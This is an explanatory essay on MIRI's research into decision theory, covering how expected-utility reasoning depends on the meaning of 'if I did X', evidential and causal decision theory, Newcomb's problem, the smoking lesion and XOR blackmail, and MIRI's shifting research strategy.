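# MIRI's decision theory research: how beliefs become choices and what "if I did X" means

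## Why probabilities and preferences do not yet settle a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person or a machine, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Economists, statisticians and philosophers mostly use the same tools: probabilities for what the agent believes, numbers for what it wants, and a rule for combining the two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded in 2000, works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. For some years its researchers studied how an agent comparing two actions should work out what would happen if it took each one. Most people who use decision theory take this step for granted, but MIRI's researchers thought that nobody had yet explained the "if" precisely enough for a machine to follow.

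"If I did X" can mean at least four things: "supposing I learned that I do X", "if my doing X caused things to go differently", "if my way of deciding had X as its result", or "given a proof of what follows from my doing X". These readings often lead to the same action. When they don't, two agents with the same beliefs and desires can do opposite things, and each can claim to have followed the standard rule.

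### An umbrella and four numbers

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with someone about to take a long walk who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and the walker values the four outcomes like this:

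| | Rain (30%) | Dry (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0, so the walker should take the umbrella.

The walker also has a record of her last hundred walks, which she trusts as a guide to the next one. She took the umbrella on 40 of them, and it rained on 24 of those. She left it at home on the other 60, and it rained on 6 of those. The overall chance of rain is still 30%, but it rained on 60% of the walks with the umbrella and only 10% of the walks without it, perhaps because a half-heard radio forecast sways her without her noticing.

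She could put the probability of rain *if she takes the umbrella* at 60%, the share of umbrella walks on which it rained, or at 30%, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. If she uses 30% in both rows, she gets the result above and takes the umbrella. If she uses 60% in the upper row and 10% in the lower, taking it scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8 and leaving it scores 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.0, so she leaves it at home.

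Most people would call the second calculation silly, because leaving an umbrella at home doesn't prevent rain. They may well be right, but their judgement relies on knowing how umbrellas and weather work, which the four counts don't show. The counts give a complete probability distribution over rain and umbrellas, and both 30% and 60% follow from it by correct arithmetic. Data from another thousand walks would only make both figures more precise.

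### The formula and its placeholder

Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, and Yudkowsky put the gap into the notation itself. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an action in a form that they draw from a 1978 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here *a* is an action, *x* is everything the agent has observed so far, and o₁, o₂, o₃, ... are the possible outcomes. U(oⱼ) is the utility of outcome oⱼ, and P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) is the probability that oⱼ comes about in the hypothetical scenario where the agent, having observed *x*, does *a*. Σⱼ means multiplying the utility by the probability for each outcome and adding the results. The agent then takes the action with the highest total.

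Everything in this formula has a settled meaning except the hooked arrow, which stands for the "if" and is left undefined. In the umbrella case, the arrow covers both the 60% and the 30%.

In 1999, the philosopher James Joyce published a theorem about an agent that ranks its preferences, and judges how likely things are, under various suppositions. If those rankings and judgements satisfy certain axioms, the agent will want to maximise the quantity above, subject to some set of constraints on the arrow. The theorem does not specify those constraints. Joyce concluded that rival decision theories disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", not about what is valuable. Two people can agree on how much better it is to be dry than wet, hold identical beliefs about the weather, and still disagree about whether to take an umbrella.

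Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a procedure. The agent keeps a model of the world, which could be a full probability distribution or something much rougher. For each action, it alters a copy of the model to represent the world in which it takes that action. It then calculates an expected utility from each altered copy and takes the action with the highest. They call the altered copy a "hypothetical", and a decision theory has to specify what goes into the original model and how to alter it. They compare a hypothetical to notes made on scratch paper for a calculation and then thrown away, and they insist that it is not a belief. An agent can imagine leaving the umbrella at home without believing that it will do so, or that a world in which it does so exists anywhere.

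### Two ways of supposing

Philosophers had studied "if" closely long before anyone wanted to program it. English has two kinds of conditional sentence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the contrast with a pair about Lee Harvey Oswald and the killing of John F. Kennedy in 1963:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

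The first sentence is an *indicative* conditional, and it is plainly true. Kennedy was assassinated, so if Oswald did not kill him, someone else did. The second is a *subjunctive* conditional, which many writers also call a counterfactual. Few people would accept it unless they believed a second gunman was ready.

We use what we know differently when we assess the two sentences. For the indicative, we keep our knowledge of the murder, suppose that Oswald was innocent, and infer what that means about the actual world. For the subjunctive, we go back to a point before the shooting, remove Oswald's shot, and work out what would have happened next. We can no longer assume that Kennedy died, because his death depended on that shot.

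The example goes back to the philosopher Ernest Adams, who gave a slightly different version in 1970. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams thought the subjunctive "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would be alive today" was justified, but thought it unjustified to say that if Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy then Kennedy *is* alive today. Adams held that conditionals are neither true nor false, but this hardly matters for decision theory, since the formula uses a degree of confidence anyway.

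Yudkowsky and Soares apply this contrast to choice with an example in which an agent can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you learn that she took the $1, she presumably had a reason; perhaps a strange man nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. So on the indicative reading, "if she took the $1" suggests that she came out ahead. But suppose she is about to take the $100, and you ask what would have happened if she had taken the $1 instead. She would have been $99 poorer. You don't imagine the strange man in this case, because you aren't trying to explain her choice.

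Grammar gives little help to someone who has yet to choose, because "If I take the dollar, I'll be worse off" has the same wording whichever operation the speaker has in mind. Declaring that choices call for the subjunctive does not settle the matter either. When we imagine that Oswald did not fire, we automatically keep the motorcade's route and the weather in Dallas as they were. An agent that imagines acting differently must also hold some things fixed and let others change. Many decision theorists who agree on using counterfactuals still disagree about which things to hold fixed.

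### Newcomb's problem

The umbrella puzzle seems easy because everyone agrees on what umbrellas can do. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a case in which people disagree about what an act can do, and it has been the standard test of decision theories ever since. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B.

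A predictor filled the boxes. She has been right in 99% of similar past predictions. She put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dollar amounts can stand for utilities, as they do in Yudkowsky and Soares. The agent still needs a value for the arrow, which is the probability that box B is full *if she takes both boxes*. If the predictor is equally reliable about both kinds of people, box B is full for 1% of those who take both boxes and 99% of those who take only box B. But the money is already in the box or it isn't, and her choice now can't change that. On that view, she should use the same probability that the box is full, whatever it is, in both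 rows of her calculation. As with the umbrella, the recommended choice depends on which probabilities she uses. Whether the two cases are alike is disputed, because the predictor, unlike a rain cloud, studies the agent.

A predictor this good is fairly ordinary when the chooser is software, though perhaps unrealistic when the chooser is human. Anyone who has a program's source code can in principle run it on a given input and see what it does. Nor does the predictor have to be perfect, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a common misconception in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. In their example, an artificial agent faces a Newcomb-like problem when dealing with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

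### What a program could have done

Thinking about programs also reveals a difficulty that arises even without a predictor. Soares and Benja Fallenstein, then a fellow researcher at MIRI, begin with the obvious recipe, which is to list the available actions, work out the expected utility of each, and pick the best. They point out that this assumes we know which actions are available and what "would happen" if the agent took one of them.

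Even the list of actions can be hard to draw up. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell with a genetic algorithm, a search program that repeatedly varies its best designs and keeps the improvements. Its task was to evolve an oscillating circuit, which produces a regular signal, but it turned the circuit tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. No sensible list of its options written in advance would have included making a radio. Soares and Fallenstein set this problem aside and concentrate on what happens once the list is given.

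A program might control a heater by reading the temperature, computing an expected utility for "on" and another for "off", and returning the option with the higher utility. Suppose it returns "on" at 12 degrees. Because it is deterministic, it returns "on" every time it runs at 12 degrees, so the statement "at 12 degrees this program returns *off*" is false in the same way as a wrong sum. Yet the program reached "on" partly by assigning a value to "off". It is unclear what that value describes, because there is no situation in which the program, working properly, returns "off" at 12 degrees.

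For a real heater, the programmer can avoid the question by writing a small model of the room that treats the heater's state as a free input and leaves out the program that will supply it. This stops working once the program has to reason about a world that contains the program itself, because others hold copies of it or try to predict it, or because the amount of computing it does can overheat the machine it runs on. The model then includes a part that computes "on", but the agent must still consider "off". Soares and Fallenstein ask how to construct an environment "in which a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't". They judged that no satisfactory theory of how to do this existed.

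Probabilities alone can mislead an agent about what would happen if it acted differently. The agent could look at the possible states of the world in which it takes another action and see how they turn out, but those states may be unusual in other ways. Suppose an agent made of reliable code is going to turn left, and a good enough model of the agent reflects this. In nearly all the remaining states where it turns right, its hardware has failed. If the agent uses those states to learn what lies down the right-hand road, it finds a broken computer, even if the grocery store it wants to reach is on that road.

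Another reply is that the agent does not know what it will do until it has finished deciding, so every option is open from its point of view. This is true, but it explains only why the agent may consider turning right, not what it should expect to find there. The arrow in the formula requires that expectation.

### Why MIRI took this up

Some of the main ideas in this line of work came from outside MIRI. In 2009, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, posted updateless decision theory on an internet forum. It proposes following the rule that looks best before one's observations come in. Yudkowsky wrote a long treatment of related ideas in 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares list both among the forerunners of their own theory, along with the work of academic philosophers such as Wolfgang Spohn and David Gauthier. Soares and Fallenstein made the case for decision theory as a research area in 2014. Scott Garrabrant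 and Abram Demski later treated it as part of a wider problem they called embedded agency, which is how to describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and is made of the same parts. MIRI called the whole field Agent Foundations.

The stated motive was safety. Soares and Fallenstein argue that passing tests is weak evidence that a very capable system will decide well, because it may meet situations that its programmers neither tested nor imagined. The improvised radio is a small example of this. Greater confidence requires understanding why a method of deciding should work in unfamiliar conditions, and to understand that, one must first be able to define a good decision.

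MIRI's researchers did not expect anyone to run the definition. Soares divided the task into two stages. The first assumes unlimited knowledge, including knowledge of every mathematical truth, and requires only writing down what "the best available action" means. The second asks how a computer with very large but finite power could come close to finding that action. Neither stage yields a practical program, but the answers would describe what practical shortcuts should approximate.

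Rob Bensinger, who has long handled much of MIRI's public writing, said that counterfactuals and a few related puzzles mark holes in the current understanding of good reasoning, and that people who build powerful reasoners without filling those holes are working partly blind. He denied that the project was an attempt to pick a decision theory and install it in an AI. He drew a comparison with probability theory. Evolution needed no theory of probability to produce creatures that cope with uncertainty, but an engineer who lacked the theory would have trouble predicting which designs would work or tracing the cause of a failure. Soares compared it to gravity and rockets, since designing a rocket is very different from discovering the law of gravitation but goes much better for people who already know the law.

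Some machine-learning researchers doubted that the comparison holds. They expected the first powerful AI systems to come out of messy training methods, and thought that work like MIRI's would contribute about as little to understanding them as it had to understanding AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The reply was that similar older theory, such as probability and game theory, had contributed a good deal to building such programs. That shows that abstract theory can become useful, sometimes after decades, but it gives no reason to think that MIRI's theory would become useful soon enough, and MIRI's leaders eventually decided that they did not have enough time.

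According to its January 2024 strategy update (MIRI 2024), MIRI began concentrating on Agent Foundations in 2013. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. By 2020 its leaders judged that effort largely a failure. The Agent Foundations team continued at the same size, and MIRI did not push to expand it. After 2023 the institute prioritized policy and public communication over all research.

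MIRI announced in June 2024 that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI (2024) explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, but the speed of AI progress had made them increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. Their pessimism was about timing, so it leaves open whether the question about "if" is a good one and whether the proposed answers are right.

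MIRI still does some technical work. MIRI (2025) described a communications team, a governance team and a small amount of in-house alignment research, and the institute's *Research* web page calls alignment research "a fairly small part" of its activities. Duleba (2026), a former manager of the communications team, wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that the institute never stopped doing such research and only made it a smaller share of its work. None of these accounts mentions current work on decision theory. MIRI's June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), does not mention any either. It reports a daily AI news service, six papers on technical governance and a campaign for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development.

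## "If I did X" read as evidence

The simplest way to interpret "if I did X" is to treat X as a piece of news. The agent supposes she has just learned that she will do X, revises her other probabilities to match, and judges how good her prospects now are. Statisticians call this revision conditioning. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that she should choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on her doing it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the rule its standard form in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965.

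In the notation used earlier, EDT replaces P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) with an ordinary conditional probability:

V(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ | a, x) · U(oⱼ)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(q | p) is the probability that p and q are both true divided by the probability that p is true. For the walker, the probability of rain given an umbrella is the 60% from her record, so if she uses that record directly in the formula, she leaves the umbrella at home.

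There is still a good reason to condition on the action. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a student who draws a table with one column for passing an exam and one for failing. Not studying comes out better in each column, so she concludes that she needn't study. She has overlooked that studying makes her more likely to pass. Conditioning corrects this mistake automatically, because her probability of passing is higher given that she studies than given that she doesn't. A programmer who adopted EDT would have to supply probabilities and utilities, but no separate account of what causes what.

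### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

In Newcomb's problem, the news that you take only box B is excellent, because the predictor is right 99% of the time:

- Only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box, unless she starts out certain that she will take both. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the first figure as $999,000 at one point, but elsewhere they get $990,000 from the same probabilities.) With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

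People who take one box tend to leave with more money, and evidentialists have long taunted their opponents with the question "Why ain'cha rich?" The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argue that because one-boxers foreseeably do better on average, a theory that favours two boxes commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, give the usual reply that this compares the wrong groups. Among people whose box B is full, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more, and the same is true among people whose box B is empty. One-boxers mostly find box B full, but two-boxers don't count this in favour of taking one box, since the choice doesn't affect what is in box B.

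The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms, has the same structure without the predictor. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of a fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000, and she can't tell whether she has the lesion. If she treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion, she gets the same expected values as above, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking, so she abstains.

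Nearly everyone finds this absurd, since she gives up a pleasure and gains no protection. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent can't treat the two problems differently. In each, something outside her control settles whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure thousand. They concluded that if abstaining is foolish, so is taking one box. In 1981 David Lewis, a leading defender of the causal view, called EDT "an irrational policy of managing the news" and said that it commends the ostrich as rational.

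### Knowing one's own mind

Jordan Howard Sobel's 1986 paper *Metatickles and Ratificationism* describes a range of evidentialist replies. They include charges that such problems are incoherent or irrelevant, plain stonewalling ("Just one box for me, thank you"), and arguments that an ideal agent who applies EDT properly will take both boxes after all. The best known of these arguments is Ellery Eells's tickle defence.

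The lesion presumably makes people smoke by producing a craving, which the agent can feel. Once she knows she has the craving, she already has evidence of the lesion, and lighting a cigarette adds no more. Her probability of cancer is then the same whether or not she smokes, so EDT favours smoking.

In the umbrella case, suppose the walker learns to notice the inclination that the half-heard forecast gives her. The chance of rain is 60% on mornings when she feels it and 10% on other mornings, whatever she then does. With the inclination, taking the umbrella scores 6.8 and leaving it scores 4.0. Without it, taking the umbrella scores 7.8 and leaving it scores 9.0. She now takes the umbrella on the right days, although she still uses only conditional probabilities.

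An agent won't always have a twinge or a craving to notice, so Eells argued for something more general, a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the argument. The act and the state of the world it seems to reveal have a common cause. In a rational agent, that cause can affect the act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. She believes this, and she knows what her beliefs and desires are. She therefore can't learn anything more about the common cause from the act, so EDT and causal decision theory agree.

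For this defence to work, the agent must know her own mind accurately at the moment of choice, and nothing may push her towards an act except through the reasons she is weighing. The defence would not cover a lesion that acted directly on her hand. It also applies to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works from beliefs and desires that the agent can inspect, EDT favours taking both boxes, and the evidentialist can no longer argue against her rivals that people who take one box end up richer.

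Jeffrey's version relied on the beliefs and desires that the agent has at the end of deliberation. Skyrms asked whether an evidential agent would ever get that far. In his model, she becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently looks better, and the link between her act and the million weakens as she grows sure of what she will do. The million is worth a thousand times the sure $1,000, so taking one box looks better as long as it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. An agent who starts out undecided drifts towards taking one box until that difference shrinks to exactly 0.1 points and the two acts look equally good. She stalls there, nearly certain of taking one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who already leans heavily towards taking both boxes ends up doing so.

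Eells replied that an agent in a hurry won't accept being stuck. Huttegger objects that EDT doesn't include a preference for haste, and he changes a different assumption. He has the link fade as deliberation goes on, whether or not the agent is becoming surer of her choice, and disappear by the end. Then practically every starting point leads to taking both boxes. He calls the result modest, since EDT and causal decision theory can still disagree when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choice. The result also assumes that the link disappears, which is most of what Eells needed to show.

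Jeffrey's other remedy was ratification, which he added in the 1983 edition of his book. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent when she supposes that she has finally decided on it. If she has decided to take only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full. She then expects $990,000 from carrying out her decision and $991,000 from taking both boxes instead, so the decision is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, box B is 1% likely to be full. She then expects $11,000 from going through with it and $10,000 from switching, so this decision is ratifiable, as is the decision to smoke.

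Ratification requires the agent to know what she has decided before she acts, and to think she might still do something else. The predictor must also respond to her decision rather than to the movement of her hand, because otherwise a last-minute switch would correlate with a different prediction. Isaacs and Levinstein also mention that in some problems no act is ratifiable, which leaves the agent with no permissible option.

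Ahmed defended EDT in a 2014 book and accepts that it sometimes disagrees with causal decision theory. He uses the tickle defence for cases like the lesion, where a common cause works through motives the agent can detect, but he takes one box in Newcomb's problem. He holds that an act matters to a chooser only for what it indicates about the outcomes, whether or not it causes them. In 2021 he answered Lewis's jibe by saying that "ostrich" covers several different faults. A real ostrich would take a pill that made it believe everything was wonderful. EDT doesn't favour the pill, because the agent judges its effects by her current beliefs, according to which people who take such pills are no better off.

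The smoking lesion is therefore a weak argument against EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this, calling the problem "badly confused" and advising philosophers to abandon it.

### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a case in which self-knowledge would not help. In their example, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. There are rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and it puts the chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million, at 0.4%. An AI researcher known for her honesty has the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. She finds out whether there is a scandal, then predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million if she sent it a certain message. She sends the message in only two cases, when there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or when there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The message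 explains all this and asks for the money.

An evidential agent that receives the message pays. It reasons that, given the message and that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas given the message and that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million.

The researcher had nothing to do with the scandal, and the payment can't prevent one. The cost of the policy is clearest if one compares an agent that would pay with an agent that would refuse, before either of them hears anything:

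| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Message arrives; loses $100 million | No message; loses $150 million |
| Would refuse | No message; loses nothing | Message arrives; loses $150 million |

The agent that would pay has an expected loss of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. The agent that would refuse has an expected loss of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. Both suffer scandals equally often. Willingness to pay affects only when the message arrives, so it comes almost every time for the agent that would pay and almost never for the agent that would refuse.

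In the version later papers use, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage, and gets a letter from an honest predictor asking for $1,000. The predictor has sent it if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she won't. Logicians call "exactly one of these" XOR, for "exclusive or", hence the name XOR Blackmail. Yudkowsky, in *Termite dilemma*, objects to the word "blackmail", and he has a point, because the predictor didn't bring the termites and isn't threatening anybody. The $1,000 buys only the good news that the rumour is false.

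*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) treats cases like this as decisive against EDT and calls the correlation between paying and having a sound house spurious. Among all homeowners, those who would pay have termites exactly as often as those who would refuse. But the predictor sends the letter only to those who would pay and have sound houses, or who would refuse and have termites, so the correlation is perfect among recipients. The evidential agent acts on that correlation and pays.

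Yudkowsky and Soares argue that neither the tickle defence nor ratification helps here, because the agent pays even with perfect knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, and even if it knows that it is going to pay. They are right about the case as they describe it, where the researcher is a perfect predictor, but self-knowledge fails only when the researcher knows the agent's final act better than the agent does. Suppose instead that the researcher could read only the agent's inclination, and the agent could read it too. An agent that notices it is inclined to pay, and then gets the message, can infer that there is no scandal, whatever it then does, so it may as well keep the money.

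The same condition determines what EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. Abram Demski made this point in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation, published by Bensinger, between MIRI researchers and staff of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. An evidential agent will learn to take one box if the predictor knows its choice better than it does, and both boxes otherwise. Eells's defence therefore fails in both problems if the predictor is perfect. The evidential agent then gets rich in Newcomb's problem but loses $100 million on 99.6% of occasions in Evidential Blackmail, where its choice is much harder to defend by pointing to the money it ends up with.

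### Is conditioning to blame, or updating?

Defenders of EDT can use the table of losses to argue that the case is an objection to deciding from updated beliefs, not to the evidential reading of "if." Suppose the agent uses conditioning to choose its response before any message arrives. The chance of a scandal is 0.4% given either that it would pay or that it would refuse, so conditioning yields exactly the two expected losses above, and the agent resolves to refuse. The problem arises only when it first updates on the message and then conditions on its act.

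Even within MIRI, XOR Blackmail did not rule out the evidential reading. In the same conversation, Scott Garrabrant said the case separates causal decision theory from "updateful" EDT, which takes the letter into account before choosing. He partly held that an updateless EDT, which picks the rule that looks best before observations come in, is correct for an ideal reasoner. But he added that reasoners who naively pretend to be ideal risk catastrophe, and that causal methods may cope better with the flawed beliefs real agents have.

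An ordinary evidential agent can sometimes foresee the problem, but if it can't bind itself, it has only odd ways to avoid it. For example, it would do well to send the researcher's messages to a spam folder unread. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a related case in which the experimenters will reveal what is in box B unless the agent pays them $1. An agent that follows EDT knows that it will take both boxes once it has seen the contents, and that a good predictor will therefore have left box B empty. So it pays the dollar to stay ignorant. Here, at least, the payment achieves something, because it stops the agent's later self from making a choice it now regards as bad.

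Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, offers a defence that doesn't require the agent to give up updating. If the researcher predicts the agent by simulating it, an agent reading the message can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. A simulated agent's answer helps determine whether the real one gets the message, and the chance of a scandal at that stage is still 0.4%. An agent that gives this possibility enough weight has reason to refuse, much as if it were choosing in advance. The defence fails if the researcher instead makes her prediction by a proof about the source code, without running anything that resembles the agent's experience, because the agent then has no such reason to doubt that it is the real one.

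Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, since other theories favour one box for reasons that have nothing to do with news. They agree that XOR Blackmail supports Lewis's charge, and offer a case without an exotic predictor. Captors flip a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is also red. The captors then erase his memory. He is certain he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

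Paying can't affect the coin, but if John is someone who pays, red lights are more common and each one is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate the probabilities for a version in which one light is bright and the other dim, to avoid a dispute about how to reason when two experiences are indistinguishable. When John sees red, his probability of torture is 90% given that he doesn't pay and about 86.7% given that he does, so if he follows EDT, he pays the dollar. People who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and are poorer, so the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument now counts against the evidentialist.

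This case is cleaner than the letter, but an evidentialist can still avoid paying in the same way, by choosing a rule before the first light. At that point, John's probability of torture is 50% whether his rule is to pay or to refuse, so he does better to refuse and keep the dollar.

Anthony DiGiovanni disputes a related argument in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). The paper is about how people should revise their beliefs when they learn that they are one of several possible observers. Some critics reject certain methods of doing this because they lead to bad choices when combined with EDT. DiGiovanni answers that a method of forming beliefs can be justified on its own grounds, and that working badly with a decision theory does not refute it. The letter raises a similar difficulty. A homeowner who intends to refuse and receives the letter has termites, and no evidentialist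 denies that she should believe it. To defend conditioning, the evidentialist must explain why the homeowner should leave that belief out of her decision.

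## "If I did X" read as a cause

One reason for the homeowner who gets the termite letter to keep her $1,000 is that paying won't get rid of any termites. Causal decision theory (CDT) generalises that reason. Under CDT, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects and give no weight to what the act would merely reveal. In his notes to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Bensinger calls CDT the dominant theory among working decision theorists.

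Reading "if" causally means holding fixed whatever the act doesn't influence. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) gives the example of two people on a roof with no safety net below. One says that if the other jumped, she would die. The other answers that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net and she would live. Neither seems to have said anything false. The first speaker holds fixed the missing net, and the second holds fixed her wish to live. CDT needs the first speaker's kind of "if", because jumping doesn't affect whether there is a net.

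"The act with the best effects" is still imprecise. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment imagines that you and Mary each have a button. Whoever presses first makes the world better the next morning, and the other button then does nothing. You have until 8 p.m. to press, and you are certain that Mary will press shortly after that. If you press, your act causes the improvement. But the world will improve even if you don't, so unless you want the credit, you have no reason to press. An agent should therefore compare how things would turn out under each act, rather than add up the good results that each act would cause.

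### Counterfactuals, imaging and intervention

In their 1978 version, Gibbard and Harper read the arrow in the formula as an ordinary counterfactual. They weight each outcome *o* by the agent's probability that "if I were to do *a*, *o* would come about" is true. Philosophers usually explain such sentences with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On this account, the sentence is true if, among the worlds where the agent does *a*, *o* happens in those that are otherwise most like the actual one.

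This can fail when chance is involved. Suppose a bet is sure to lose you either $99 or $100, chosen at random. If you turn it down, there may be no fact about which amount you would have lost. Then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, so both get probability zero, and the formula values the bet at $0, the same as declining it.

Lewis's version of 1981 avoids this. It uses *dependency hypotheses*, each of which is a complete account of how outcomes depend on the agent's options, including the chances where chance plays a part. The agent spreads her probability over these hypotheses, works out how good each act is under each of them, and takes the average:

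U(a) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · V(a, Kᵢ)

Here Kᵢ is a dependency hypothesis and V(a, Kᵢ) is the value of doing *a* if that hypothesis is true. With even chances, the bad bet is now worth −$99.50.

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, shows that these theories, along with Sobel's and Joyce's, all fit one formula and differ only in how they carry out an operation called imaging. The walker's hundred walks show how it differs from conditioning:

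| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Took the umbrella | 24 | 16 |
| Left it at home | 6 | 54 |

To condition on taking the umbrella, she throws away the bottom row. It rained on 24 of the remaining 40 walks, or 60%. To image on taking it, she moves each walk in the bottom row to the most similar cell in the top row, which is the one with the same weather. The top row now holds 24 + 6 = 30 rainy walks and 16 + 54 = 70 dry ones, so the chance of rain is 30%, and she takes the umbrella.

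She keeps the weather the same when she moves a walk because of what she knows about umbrellas, not because of the counts. When an act's result depends on chance, a world's probability can be divided among several worlds instead of moving to just one. Lewis in effect sets the shares by the objective chances at the time of choice, while Sobel and Joyce explain them through counterfactual conditionals.

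The version closest to something a machine could run comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It uses a causal graph, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. For the termite letter, the arrows are:

- from termites and from the homeowner's disposition to the letter;
- from the letter and from her disposition to her payment;
- from termites and from her payment to her losses.

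To evaluate paying, the agent intervenes on the payment:

1. Cut the arrows that lead into the payment, so that neither the letter nor her disposition controls it.
2. Set the payment to "yes".
3. Recalculate what lies downstream of it, which here is only her losses.

Pearl writes the result as P(· | do(payment = yes)). Termites are upstream of the payment, so their probability stays at *q*, the value the homeowner gave it after reading the letter. Paying has an expected loss of $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, and refusing has an expected loss of $1,000,000*q*, so she refuses whatever *q* is. Conditioning on the payment, unlike intervening, would have treated it as evidence about what is upstream and lowered the probability of termites. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adopts this form of CDT as its official one. Soares and Fallenstein point out that statisticians' "potential outcomes" and the decision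 networks in many simpler AI systems use the same idea.

### The box and the twin

Newcomb's problem now needs no information about how good the predictor is. Let *p* be the agent's probability that box B is full. Her choice doesn't affect the contents, so she uses *p* in both rows:

- Only box B: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for every value of *p*, including the 1% an agent would use if she trusted the predictor and was sure she would take both.

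Predictors are not essential to this. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic programs that play it once, each knowing that the other is identical. The table shows the first player's payoff:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

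Let *p* now be the probability that the other program cooperates. The two programs don't influence each other, so intervening on one doesn't change *p*. Cooperating is worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. CDT therefore recommends defecting. Both programs defect, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got if both had cooperated. Cooperating here is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is evidence of a good outcome but doesn't cause one.

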